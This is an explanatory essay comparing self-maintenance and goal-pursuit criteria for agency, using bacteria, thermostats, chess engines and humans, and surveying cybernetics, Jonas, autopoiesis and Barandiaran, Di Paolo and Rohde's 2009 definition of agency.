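# Self-maintenance or goal pursuit: two criteria for what counts as an agent

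## What the question is, and the systems used to test it

An agent is something that acts, as a dog does when it chases a ball. The ball is not an agent, because things merely happen to it. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists all use the word. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) starts from a rough description that most of them would accept, that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They disagree about what it takes to have a goal and what "by itself" rules out.

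Under the self-maintenance criterion, an agent is something that keeps itself going. It builds and repairs its own organisation, and it has goals because there are things it must do to continue existing. Enactivists, who explain the mind as an outgrowth of the activity by which living things sustain themselves, generally hold this view, as do many researchers in artificial life. Under the goal-pursuit criterion, an agent is anything we can explain or predict well as pursuing goals, whatever it is made of and however it came by those goals. Decision theorists and many AI researchers hold this view, along with followers of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who recommends predicting a system by treating it as rational (the "intentional stance"). Both criteria count bacteria and people as agents, but they give different results for thermostats and chess engines. Supporters of the two criteria also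 disagree about how people come to have values.

Both criteria differ from the standard view of agency in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard view to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, for whom agency is the capacity to act intentionally, which typically means acting for a reason. On the causal theory that grew out of Davidson's work, a movement counts as an intentional action when the right beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. Davidson thought only humans had such attitudes, because he thought they required language. Pacherie (2026) points out in *Agency* that a theory that starts from human intentional action has trouble giving a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. The two criteria start instead from conditions that a bacterium might meet.

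### Four systems

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, swims by rotating six to eight rigid filaments called flagella. When they all turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that drives the cell forward in a fairly straight line, called a "run". When they turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, which changes its direction. Howard Berg's tracking studies revealed this pattern in the 1970s, according to *The type IV pilus steering committee* (2025), a review of bacterial movement. When there is nothing to swim towards, the cell wanders at random. Its runs then last about a second on average and cover about 35 micrometres, according to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*. A tumble takes about a tenth of a second and, in a thin liquid, changes the cell's direction by an average of 68 degrees.

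In a sugar gradient, the wandering drifts toward higher concentrations, which biologists call chemotaxis. The cell is too small to compare the sugar at its two ends, so it compares the present with the recent past. Its response to any steady concentration fades back to the starting level, so it responds only to changes. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* describes this as a rudimentary form of memory. When the concentration is rising, a chain of proteins between the receptors and the motors makes tumbles rarer, so runs up the gradient last longer. The cell steers only by adjusting how long it keeps its current heading. *A Multi-Scale Approach to Modeling E. coli Chemotaxis* explains that the motors run on protons flowing back into the cell across its membrane. The cell's metabolism has to keep pumping those protons out, using energy from food such as the sugar it is moving toward.

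A thermostat is much simpler. It has a temperature sensor, a set point that someone dials in, and a switch that controls a heater. A typical thermostat set to 20 degrees might turn the heater on when the temperature drops to 19.5 and off when it reaches 20.5. This gap keeps the heater from switching on and off every few seconds.

A chess engine combines a search with an evaluation. The search runs through the available moves, the opponent's replies and the moves that could follow, and the evaluation gives each position the search reaches a number for how promising it is. The design goes back to Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), which proposed ranking moves by minimax, valuing each move on the assumption that the opponent will answer it as well as possible. Suppose move A allows replies that lead to positions worth +0.5 and +1 to the engine, and move B allows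 replies worth −1 and +3. The opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the engine, so A is worth +0.5 and B is worth −1, and the engine plays A even though B could lead to +3. A refinement called alpha-beta search reaches the same answer with less work. Once it has found that A guarantees +0.5, it can drop B on meeting the reply worth −1, because no other reply could raise B's value.

Stockfish is a free chess engine that volunteers maintain. Its developers say that version 18, released in 2026, can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware and is stronger than any human even on old machines. A neural network scores the positions, and Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes how the developers trained the original network on the evaluations of millions of positions. Stronger play does not change the procedure, which is to search positions, score them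 and pick a move.

An adult human being is the most complicated of the four systems. The body repairs its tissues, which is the kind of upkeep a bacterium does, and it regulates its temperature somewhat like a thermostat, shivering or sweating to stay near 37 degrees. People plan, as chess engines in a sense do, but over years and about almost anything. They can also have attitudes towards their own motives. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to be moved by that desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his argument, Harry Frankfurt thought this ability was what made someone a person.

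### The ideas both sides rely on

A system is whatever part of the world one singles out for study, and its environment is everything else that can affect it or that it can affect. Someone has to draw the boundary, and there is often more than one sensible place to put it. The room's temperature is an outside input if the system is only the thermostat box on the wall, but an internal variable if the system also includes the heater and the room. Barandiaran and colleagues give the example of a table, pen, paper, computer and lamp, which make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. They think that living things, by contrast, mark themselves off from their surroundings, whether or not anyone observes them.

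**Negative feedback** is control by error. The system measures how far it is from some state and acts to shrink the gap. It is an old trick: Ktesibios, the inventor of an early water clock, used it to hold the water in his clock at a constant level, in much the way a flush toilet refills its tank, as *The Things We Do* recounts. In its simplest form, if *x* is the present state, *g* the goal state and *k* the strength of the correction, each step gives

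*x*(next) = *x* + *k*(*g* − *x*).

The remaining error is then (1 − *k*) times what it was. With *k* = 0.5 the error halves at every step. With *k* between 1 and 2 the system overshoots, but by less each time, and it settles. Above 2 it overshoots by more each time and never settles. So a system may have a goal state and a feedback loop and still fail to reach the goal because it corrects too much.

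A system is at thermodynamic equilibrium when its temperatures, pressures and concentrations have evened out and there are no net flows. A cup of coffee that has gone cold is close to equilibrium. A living cell stays far from it only by taking in and using energy. If metabolism stops, the proton gradient that drives the flagella leaks away, and the membrane and proteins soon start to break down without being replaced. A candle flame also lasts only as long as fuel flows through it, so this dependence isn't unique to life. But it distinguishes the bacterium from the thermostat, which can sit in a drawer for ten years and still work. The chess engine is slightly harder to classify. The computer needs a constant current to run it, but the program survives on disk with the power off, and the search does nothing to keep the current flowing.

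A norm is a standard that something can fail to meet. The laws of nature are not norms in this sense because, as Barandiaran and colleagues put it, planets cannot "fail" to follow them. A thermostat with a corroded sensor still obeys those laws, but it fails to keep the room at 20 degrees. That standard is a *derived norm*, meaning one that comes from a designer or user. Supporters of the self-maintenance criterion say that a bacterium swimming towards poison fails to meet a *self-produced norm*, a standard set by its own organisation, because the poison will destroy that organisation. Their opponents may suspect that an observer has supplied this standard too. Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for simple cases like these, so a dispute about where norms come from is also a dispute about which systems have goals.

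The goal-pursuit side uses the **utility function**, which assigns a number to each possible outcome so that the chooser always prefers the outcome with the higher number. When outcomes are uncertain, the chooser picks the option with the highest expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A chess player whose utilities are 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss is indifferent between a certain draw and an even gamble on winning or losing, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A player who always takes the draw has a different utility function, one that puts the draw above 0.5. The numbers summarise a pattern in the player's choices and need not be stored anywhere inside the player, so decision theorists can apply the idea to people, firms and programs. A chess engine's evaluation is slightly different, because it estimates how well a position is likely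 to turn out.

### Purpose as feedback, and Jonas's objection

The modern form of the dispute goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, an article in *Philosophy of Science* in which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to make purpose a respectable scientific idea again. They thought it had fallen into disrepute because people took it to involve a cause that comes later than its effect. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes the article as growing out of Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's attempt to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns, which would forecast where a plane would be by the time a shell reached it. The article became one of the founding texts of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

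Rosenblueth and colleagues looked only at a thing's output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and input (the outside events that change it), not at what is inside it. They called behaviour active if the thing itself supplies the energy for the output, and purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A roulette wheel is purposeless by design. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its behaviour is not purposeful, because its movement does not tend towards a final state. They called a torpedo that seeks its target "intrinsically" purposeful. Within purposeful behaviour, they reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A snake's strike at a frog is not teleological, because it is over too quickly for any signal from the frog to correct it on the way. An amoeba's pursuit of a source is teleological, although the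 amoeba does not anticipate where the source will go next, as a cat does when it runs to where the mouse is going to be.

They had some evidence that the comparison with machines was more than a figure of speech. A light-seeking machine that overcorrects swings wider and wider until it misses its target. Something very similar happens when a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, lifts a glass of water to drink. The hand swings more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. From this they suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The behavioural definition of purpose helped them frame this physiological hypothesis.

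Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow conceded that "may be interpreted" is so vague that it leaves their definition of purpose "operationally largely meaningless", but they kept the concept because it was useful. They tied teleology to feedback to restore precision. They also insisted that the purpose of a voluntary human act is a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation, but never quite said whether the same holds for the torpedo. The definition also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A thermostat and its heater together look active, purposeful and teleological. The thermostat alone controls energy that stays outside it, which on their scheme looks more like passive behaviour.

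They acknowledged that organisms and machines differ on the inside. Organisms are largely protein and machines largely metal, and nerves are slower and more numerous than circuits. But they knew of no difference in kind that would call for separate methods of study. Their list omits the fact that an organism, unlike a torpedo, has to keep rebuilding itself.

Hans Jonas, a philosopher who wrote on the nature of living things, built his objection on that difference. *Naturalized Teleology* (Sachs, 2023) dates its first publication to 1952, and it reappeared in Jonas's book *The Phenomenon of Life*. As Sachs reconstructs the argument, Jonas asks us to imagine a human pilot steering a torpedo, which is plainly a tool for the pilot's purpose. He then replaces the pilot with a regulator that links the sensors to the rudder. The regulator has no purpose of its own, since it is one more mechanical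 part, as unable to resist running down as the rest of the machine. Nor does it make sense to suppose that the purpose has passed to the torpedo as a whole, so the torpedo is still an instrument of somebody else's purpose. Jonas concedes that an animal's dealings with its surroundings may have the same circular form as a guided missile's. But he argues that the animal moves because it needs something, whereas feedback involves no need, concern or interest, so the torpedo has no stake in reaching its target.

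Jonas also claimed that we recognise purpose in other living things only because we are alive ourselves and know need from our own experience, so we could never discover it through physics alone. Sachs accepts the criticism of cybernetics but resists this claim. He thinks more recent work on how organisms sustain themselves can explain scientifically what a feedback loop leaves out.

The criticism of cybernetics needs a premise that Rosenblueth and colleagues never accepted, that nothing has an end of its own unless it has something to lose. Without that premise, a torpedo that tracks a dodging ship is pursuing the ship even with no pilot aboard, and the engineer's intention is part of the torpedo's history, much as breeding is part of a dog's. If the premise is true, no improvement in the guidance system could make the target matter to the torpedo. Jonas supported the premise mainly by appealing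 to what being alive is like, which will not persuade anyone who thinks purpose is a pattern in behaviour.

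## The view that an agent produces and maintains itself

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the upkeep that separates Jonas's animal from his torpedo, but without appealing to what being alive is like. They asked how the processes inside a living thing must depend on one another for it to stay alive. Enactivists later built the self-maintenance criterion on their answer, but had to add a good deal to it because Maturana and Varela had not explained how things could go better or worse for a living system, or which of the things that happen to it are its own doing.

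### Self-production

In *A Factory that Makes Itself*, Beer writes that scientists usually define life with a list. Some list the molecules that living things contain and the reactions those molecules undergo. Others list what living things typically do, such as using energy, growing, responding to stimuli and reproducing. Both kinds of list give awkward results. A bacterium that died a minute ago still has nearly all its molecules, and a mule is alive although it usually can't reproduce.

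Maturana and Varela (1972), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, defined life by its organisation. They coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-production, to replace their earlier phrase "circular organization". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components. These components interact to keep regenerating the network, and they form the boundary that makes it a distinct unit in space. In a cell, enzymes (proteins that speed up reactions) make the molecules of the membrane and help to make more enzymes. The membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart, which would slow or stop the reactions.

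A car factory makes cars and depends on outsiders for its walls, machines and repairs. The field's glossary, *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, uses "allopoiesis" for systems like this, whose operation produces something other than their own organisation. A cell is more like a factory that makes its own walls and machines. It also keeps replacing its material, so Barandiaran (2025) argues in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that it remains the same cell from one week to the next because of its organisation rather than its matter.

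Journals turned down Maturana and Varela's long manuscript on the subject. The idea first reached English readers in a short paper built around a computer simulation, by Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*. The simulated world is a two-dimensional grid full of "substrate", the raw material, with a catalyst somewhere in it. When two substrate elements are next to the catalyst, they can combine into a "link":

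catalyst + 2 substrate → catalyst + link + hole

The catalyst comes out unchanged, and the hole is the square left empty when two elements become one. Links can bond into chains, and they occasionally decay back into substrate. The particles move randomly. Substrate can pass through a chain, but the catalyst cannot.

Because links form only beside the catalyst, they collect around it, and a chain of them sometimes closes into a ring with the catalyst inside. Substrate leaks in through the ring, and the catalyst turns it into more links, which the ring also traps. When a link in the ring decays, one of these loose links can drift into the gap and mend it, so the ring can outlast the links that compose it. The ring depends on the catalyst for replacement links, and it keeps the catalyst from drifting away and the loose links from scattering.

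The 1974 paper presented this as a minimal case of autopoiesis, and it shows that a few local rules can produce a boundary that repairs itself. But the result is sensitive to the rules. In one later reconstruction of the model, when neither holes nor catalysts could cross bonded links, none of five catalysts formed a closed membrane. The network also needs a catalyst that nothing in the simulation produces, so the catalyst has to be there from the start. Kliska and Nehaniv used a three-dimensional simulation, inspired by the branching shapes called dendrites, to question whether a self-producing system needs a closed boundary.

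### Autonomy and precariousness

The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti and the American biologist Stuart Kauffman also thought that organisation was the key to living things, and they worked on models of self-sustaining chemical networks in the same period as Maturana and Varela. Autopoiesis, strictly speaking, applies only to systems that make their own physical parts. In 1979 Varela generalised it to "autonomy". According to Di Paolo and Thompson's *The Enactive Approach* (2012), he saw a similar circular organisation in the nervous system and in immune networks, and hinted that conversations might have it too. He contrasted autonomy with "allonomy", or control from outside.

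Di Paolo and Thompson give a procedure for finding out whether something is autonomous. A scientist observes some processes and interferes with them one at a time. Sometimes this only alters another process, as when she changes the setting on a thermostat and the room settles at a different temperature. Sometimes it stops the other process altogether, as when she unplugs the air conditioner and nothing regulates the temperature. In the second case she has found an enabling condition, and she draws an arrow from the process she stopped to the one that stopped as a result. She may eventually notice a set of processes in which each has an arrow coming in from another member and an arrow going out to another member. Di Paolo and Thompson call this "operational closure".

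A closed network in this sense can still depend on the outside world. Plants need sunlight but do nothing to keep the sun shining, so the sun is a condition of the network without being part of it. In a cell, the metabolism depends on the membrane that contains it, and the membrane depends on the metabolism that repairs it. A scientist who never looked at the membrane would miss this loop. Di Paolo and Thompson think the loop would still exist, though some critics think the observer's choices matter more than this view allows.

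Closure alone is too easily satisfied. A cellular automaton is a grid of squares in which each square's next state depends on its neighbours' present states. Once the grid settles into an unchanging pattern, every square stays as it is because its neighbours do, so the squares form a closed network. Nothing in this network is at risk, and we wouldn't normally say that it keeps itself going. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore add **precariousness**, the condition that each process would stop or run down without the support of the rest of the network.

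Closure alone does not make a system precarious, because a process can have more than one source of support. Suppose two people lean against each other, and each also has a hand on a wall. Each helps hold the other up, but if one walks away, the other stays standing. Their arrangement is precarious only if there is no wall, so that each would fall without the other. A precarious system is always decaying, because every part tends to stop and only the activity of other parts prevents this. It therefore needs a steady supply of energy and material from outside. Di Paolo and Thompson describe it as having to "buy time" against the tendencies of its own parts.

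They also conclude that no ordinary computer simulation can be fully autonomous. A programmer can include a number that shrinks unless other parts of the program replenish it, but the processes that shrink it are not themselves at risk. A model of an autonomous system is not itself autonomous, just as a model of a river is not wet. The 1974 ring therefore simulates self-production but does not produce itself.

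Precariousness is not unique to living things either. When a thin layer of liquid is heated from below, at a certain point it organises itself into rolling currents called Bénard cells. The pattern channels the movement of the molecules, and the moving molecules sustain the pattern. A tornado has the same kind of circularity. Barandiaran grants that both have a "rudimentary" sort of self but denies that they are agents. When the heat or the weather changes, they vanish and can do nothing to prevent it. They also have no parts with different functions, since every molecule in a Bénard cell contributes in the same way.

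Chemical networks can have parts with different jobs, because molecules of different shapes take part in different reactions. Barandiaran illustrates this with a "protocell", a simple precursor of a living cell, that runs on three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste and M is a membrane molecule. One molecule of A becomes B and releases a W. B becomes C and releases an M, which joins the membrane. C then combines with an F to make two molecules of A. Each turn of the cycle takes in one F and yields an extra A, one M and one W. The extra A can make up for molecules that leak out or break down. The network makes every member of the cycle, whereas nothing in the 1974 simulation made the catalyst. If the food runs out, the A's turn into C's and the cycle stops, and the membrane decays without being replaced.

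On Barandiaran's account, this network already supplies standards that its parts can meet or fail to meet. B has to produce M fast enough to replace the membrane that decays. The membrane has to let food in fast enough to keep the cycle going, but not so fast that the protocell bursts. These are the rates the protocell needs to continue existing, and nobody outside it chose them.

### Better and worse

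In their 1972 work on autopoiesis, Maturana and Varela held that living systems are purposeless and that observers bring purpose to their descriptions of them. Varela later changed his mind. In 2002 he and Andreas Weber argued that an organism's self-production gives it purposes of its own, which they took to be a scientific version of an idea in Immanuel Kant's writing on organisms.

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, agreed with the aim but thought self-production was not enough to achieve it. A network either regenerates itself or does not, so autopoiesis distinguishes only between being alive and being dead. Suppose a cell dies when its store of energy falls below 2 units. One cell has 6 units and is losing one a minute, and another has 6 units and is gaining one a minute. Both are producing themselves, so they are equally autopoietic, although at this rate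 the first has four minutes to live. If some sugar happened to drift past, the first cell might survive without ever responding to the shortage as a shortage.

An outside observer could rank the two cells by how close they are to death, but this ranking would make no difference to what the cells did. Di Paolo wanted one that would, so he proposed that some living systems have a further capacity, *adaptivity*. An adaptive system has viability conditions, the limits it must stay within to go on existing, and in at least some circumstances it can tell whether it is drifting towards or away from those limits. When it is drifting towards a limit, it changes its own state or its dealings with the environment to reverse course before reaching it. An adaptive cell losing a unit of energy a minute might start swimming, or shut down a process that uses a lot of energy, while it still has 5 units left.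 Losing energy is then worse for the cell than gaining it, in a sense that shows up in how the cell works.

Adaptivity also gives an action a structure in time, which Di Paolo divides into phases. The system senses a bad tendency, starts a mechanism to counter it, overcomes the tendency, and then switches the mechanism off. A system that merely withstands disturbances has no such sequence. Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for behaviour guided by these self-produced norms. For example, sugar is food only in relation to a cell that can live on it, and a rising concentration of sugar is good for that cell.

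Adaptivity is a much more demanding condition than self-production. The protocell with three reactions doesn't have it unless something in the protocell responds to trouble, for example a membrane that lets in less food when the internal pressure rises. But adaptivity alone doesn't explain why a cell is acting when it swims and not when a current carries it. The 2009 paper *Defining Agency* addressed that question.

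### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues began by criticizing existing definitions of an agent for using the words "perceive", "act" and "goal" without explaining them. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook called an agent anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors (the parts with which it acts, such as wheels or arms). The computer scientist Pattie Maes called it a system that tries to fulfil goals in a complex, changing environment. Someone who doesn't know whether a robot is an agent is unlikely to know whether it really acts or has goals. So Barandiaran and colleagues went back to the rough description of an agent as a system that does something by itself according to a norm, and drew a condition from each part.

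The **individuality** condition requires that a system itself determine what belongs to it. On this view, a clock fails the condition because, although its parts hang together physically, what belongs to it "as a clock" depends on its use in telling the time. The view treats robots in much the same way, since an observer gives both clocks and robots their identity.

They then argue that observers can't confer identity on every agent. An observer who marks off a system from its surroundings is already an agent. If that observer's identity depends on another observer, the second needs a third, and so on without end. The regress stops only at something that distinguishes itself from its surroundings without an observer. Jonas had made a similar argument about artefacts. We can treat a repaired ship as the same ship because we remember it and agree to call it the same, but our own identity as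 people who remember and agree can't come from the same source. He said that an organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

The regress argument shows that some observers must have an identity that nobody gave them, but not that every agent must. If human beings mark themselves off from the world and then draw boundaries around thermostats, the regress stops with the humans, and a thermostat could still be an agent whose boundary was drawn by someone else. Ruling this out requires the further claim that having a boundary of one's own is part of what it is to be an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues support this claim with their account of the other two conditions, in which the system's norms come from the same organisation that sets its boundary. They add that an agent with its own boundary may still depend heavily on others for its development and survival, as a child does.

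**Interactional asymmetry** is the condition that the system is a source of its interactions with its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider an account based on energy, which draws on work by Kauffman and by Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno. On this account, an agent gathers energy and channels it into work that helps to sustain it. This correctly counts a bacterium's swimming as an action, and not its bursting when water floods in. But a bird gliding to a particular branch is clearly acting too, even though the wind supplies nearly all the energy and the bird only steers with slight movements of its wings.

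A statistical account might do better. Researchers can measure whether changes inside a system reliably precede and help predict changes in its surroundings. If they do, the system is probably driving the interaction. However, some of the standard measures assume that the statistics of the data stay the same over time and that the relationships are close to linear, and living things often violate these assumptions. A more basic problem appears when we compare a person who dives off a cliff into the sea with a person who falls off it. Gravity and the air determine what happens to both of them for almost the whole descent. The difference lies in a split second at the edge, and finding it statistically would require many nearly identical jumps and falls.

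So Barandiaran and colleagues gave up the idea that the agent must be the main cause of what happens. They require only that it can change the terms on which it and the environment interact, which they call modulation. They write this as three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of the environment. dS/dt and dE/dt are the rates at which these states change at time t, and F and G are the rules that determine the rates from the present states of both. The first two equations are symmetrical, since each state affects how the other changes. Q stands for the conditions, inside the agent and in the environment, under which the rules hold. The agent can change some of these conditions, called p. Δp is the change in p, and H is the rule by which the agent's state brings it about. T is the period over which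 the agent makes the change, since it doesn't do so continuously.

For the diver, p includes the fact that she is standing on solid rock, which pushes back as she pushes on it. Then over a second or so (T) she tenses and extends her legs (changes in S), and she is no longer in contact with the rock (Δp). From that point, F and G describe a body in free fall. For the person who falls because the edge crumbles, the change comes from the environment, so the third equation doesn't describe what happened, though the rest of the fall may be almost the same. The equations also make the action depend on its setting, because the same leg movement ten metres back from the edge would have been a small hop. Barandiaran and colleagues accept very slight modulation, and in an extreme case it is enough that the agent can stop an interaction.

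They admit that the formalism is incomplete, because a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition (p) or as part of the state (S). If she puts the diver's contact with the rock into the state, the first two equations can cover the whole dive, and the asymmetry disappears from the mathematics. They think that some conditions, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, can't be rewritten in this way, but they say they would prefer a more principled account.

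**Normativity** requires the system to regulate the interaction according to a norm of its own. Tremor in Parkinson's disease shows why asymmetry isn't enough. The patient's own nervous system and muscles produce the movement, so the patient is its source, but the movement has no aim that it could achieve or fail to achieve. The norm has to follow from what the system is, whether from its bodily needs or from some other self-sustaining form of life, such as a psychological or cultural one. An observer's judgment that a movement is useful or well executed is not enough.

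Barandiaran and colleagues compare five cases:

| Case | Does it mark itself off? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction answer to its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, the container sets its limits | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes, it makes its own membrane | No, the flow is ordinary physics | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
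| Person with Parkinson's tremor | Yes, the body maintains itself | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes, it produces and repairs itself | No, the mother is | Yes, it needs to stay warm | No |
| Bacterium whose movement towards food depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes, the movement supports its self-maintenance | Yes |

In osmosis, water passes through a membrane towards the side with more dissolved material. This may help the cell, but the cell doesn't control it. Similarly, being warm satisfies a norm that comes from the kitten's own body, but the mother is the one acting. A patient having surgery is in the same position as the kitten. The table has no case of something that meets the other conditions without individuality, and on their view there couldn't be one, because there would be nothing for the activity or the norm to belong to.

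They claim that the three conditions together are sufficient for agency because they find it very hard to imagine something that meets all of them and isn't an agent. This is a reasonable way to start a definition, but it mainly tests the conditions against cases people already agree on, such as a container of gas, which almost nobody thinks acts. The table includes none of the machines the two sides disagree about.

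### The definition, applied to a bacterium

A list of conditions for agency doesn't explain what sort of thing could meet them, so Barandiaran and colleagues wanted a "generative" definition, which would describe an organisation that meets the conditions because of how it works. They define agency relative to a particular interaction, or "coupling", with the environment, so a system can be an agent in one interaction and not in another. For example, the kitten may be an agent when it crawls towards its mother, though it isn't one when it is being warmed.

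A system is an agent for a particular coupling if it is autonomous and modulates that coupling adaptively. To be autonomous, it must at least be a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. *E. coli* meets this requirement because its membrane keeps its metabolism together, its metabolism repairs the membrane, and its proton gradient lasts only as long as both do. The requirement is supposed to secure individuality by using the dependence between processes to determine what belongs to the system. A sugar molecule in the water outside doesn't belong to the cell, because the cell's activity doesn't produce it.

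The system's environment consists of the outside processes that can affect it and that it affects. For the bacterium this includes the nearby sugar, which feeds it and which it uses up. Taken literally, this definition excludes the sun from a plant's environment, since the plant has no effect on the sun, but that seems to be an accident of the phrasing. The environment may look very different to the bacterium than to a biologist with a microscope. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the cell has no access to its own movement through space. It can detect only the concentration of the attractant, which goes up and down as its flagella turn one way or the other.

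An autonomous system must also depend on its environment for conditions that the system itself specifies. The bacterium needs food, and its metabolism determines what counts as food. A chemical that keeps one species alive may be useless to another living beside it. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, norms come from this dependence. The network would run down without these conditions, so some changes in the environment help it continue and others threaten it. There is therefore something the organism *ought* to do to go on existing.

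The remaining requirements are that the system modulates the coupling and does so adaptively. To modulate it, the system must alter the constraints on how it and the environment interact. The bacterium does this when its internal chemistry makes tumbles rarer, which changes where it goes and so how much sugar it meets. The modulation is adaptive if it helps to maintain some of the processes that make up the system. A cell that swims towards sugar gets more of what keeps its metabolism going, including the proton pumps that power its swimming. So the bacterium is an agent with respect to the sugar, and its actions help it remain able to act.

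This definition avoids the circularity they complained about because it does not use the words "act", "perceive" or "goal". They say researchers shouldn't treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function that somebody outside has fixed. For a robot to count as an agent, what it does must affect its own continued activity. The definition doesn't require an agent to be alive. The processes in the network could be chemical reactions, patterns of activity in a brain or habits. Nor does every action have to respond to a threat of death. The system can also respond to an imbalance that isn't dangerous in itself, if dealing with it tends to prevent more serious trouble.

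The word "adaptive" in the definition makes it hard to account for mistakes. An agent is supposed to be able to fail to meet its norms, but taken literally, the definition counts a modulation as adaptive only if it contributes to the system's maintenance. A bacterium might swim up a gradient of something harmless that resembles its food but that it can't digest. This changes its coupling with the environment but doesn't help maintain the cell. If we apply the definition to this episode alone, the cell hasn't acted, so it can't have acted badly. To allow for mistakes, "adaptive" has to describe what a mechanism usually achieves, or what it achieved in the past. Then we need some way to decide which circumstances count as usual.

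### Can a cell respond to its own norms?

Barandiaran and colleagues list several questions that their definition leaves open. One is whether an agent includes the features of its surroundings that it creates and that come to depend on it, such as a beaver's dam. They are also unsure what to say about tools. The question that matters most for the self-maintenance criterion is how a system can be sensitive to its own norms. These norms are supposed to come from how all the processes in the system depend on one another, but no part of a bacterium detects the state of the whole system. A receptor on its surface responds to one kind of molecule, and the chain of proteins behind it responds to the receptor.

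A reflex raises the same problem, because it may protect an animal while operating almost independently of the rest of its body. Barandiaran and colleagues are unsure how to classify it. In a footnote they argue that a subsystem that regulates by a fixed rule, whatever the state of the whole system, is like an external constraint on that system, and that only regulation involving the whole system can be subject to the system's norms. If that is right, a bacterium that followed any sugar gradient whether or not it was hungry would be a doubtful case of agency. This is presumably why their table specifies a bacterium whose movement depends on its metabolism.

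For decades biologists studied bacterial chemotaxis as if metabolism made no difference to it. Di Paolo and Thompson cite a 2001 review by Gladys Alexandre and Igor Zhulin that collects evidence against this. In some species, chemicals that closely resemble a food but that the cell can't metabolise don't attract it, even though they excite its sensors. Blocking the metabolism of one attractant stops the cell from moving towards that attractant but not towards others. When another chemical that the cell can metabolise is present, it may stop responding to any of the attractants under study. These cells seem to respond to what a chemical does for them as well as to its presence.

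Matthew Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo built a computer model in 2010 to see how this might work. They represented metabolism as a cycle of reactions far from equilibrium that helps to produce more of its own ingredients, and they let the state of this cycle influence how the simulated cell moved. The cell moved towards resources and away from substances that inhibited its metabolism. It stopped pursuing resources when they were abundant or when something prevented it from using them. It could also combine several stimuli, and its behaviour depended on its history. None of this required a separate component to represent what was good for the cell. The cell moved differently when its metabolism was going badly, so the same condition set the norm and guided the behaviour.

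This is the best answer enactivists have to the question of how a cell could respond to its own norms, and it may well be correct for some bacteria. It fits *E. coli* less well. Much of that cell's chemotaxis relies on receptors that bind the attractant itself, and the cell will swim towards some chemicals it can't use. It detects whether the concentration is rising, which is usually a good sign, but it doesn't have to detect whether it is getting any food. If the self-maintenance criterion requires behaviour to track the cell's actual condition, then some of the swimming that made *E. coli* the standard example doesn't meet it. If the criterion requires only that the behaviour usually helps the cell survive, *E. coli* easily meets it, but so does a reflex that follows a fixed rule.

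Barandiaran and colleagues also describe a test that an ideal definition would pass. Someone given only the definition and a set of equations, without being told what the variables stood for, should be able to work out which variables belonged to the system and which to the environment, what norms the system had to satisfy, and whether it was an agent. The 2009 definition can't yet do this. To apply it to the bacterium, we already had to know which quantities were parts of the cell and which was its food.

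## Whether an agent has to be alive

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde concluded from their 2009 definition that living things are agents but that an agent need not be alive. Others who accept the self-maintenance criterion think that only a system with a metabolism can act. Both sides count *E. coli* as an agent but disagree about whether habits, groups of people or machines could be agents.

### The case for metabolism

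In Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno's energy-based account, some of the work a cell does builds the structures, such as enzymes and the membrane, that direct its next supply of energy. Kauffman described this as a cycle of work and constraints. A petrol engine doesn't complete this cycle, because its cylinders make the burning gas push the pistons instead of spreading out, but the engine can't make new cylinders when the old ones wear out. A cell is the source of its movements in a stronger sense, because it made the parts that turn energy into movement. Wayne Christensen and Cliff Hooker also base agency on the way living things regenerate themselves.

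This view is attractive because a cell's molecules break down whether or not anyone is watching, so the cell clearly has something to lose. Other candidates for agency seem to have something to lose only because they depend on a metabolism. A person's habits and plans, for example, end when the body dies, but the body can outlive almost any of them.

Much of what people do has no clear connection to staying alive, which is a problem for the metabolic view. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live*, gives the examples of writing a book, watching a film and voting. Supporters of the view can reply with Jonas's idea, which Barandiaran also uses, that the distance between a need and its satisfaction grows as living things become more capable. A bacterium swims straight up a sugar gradient, whereas a person may study for years to get a job that pays for food. This reply works well for studying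 but less well for voting, which rarely helps anyone get food.

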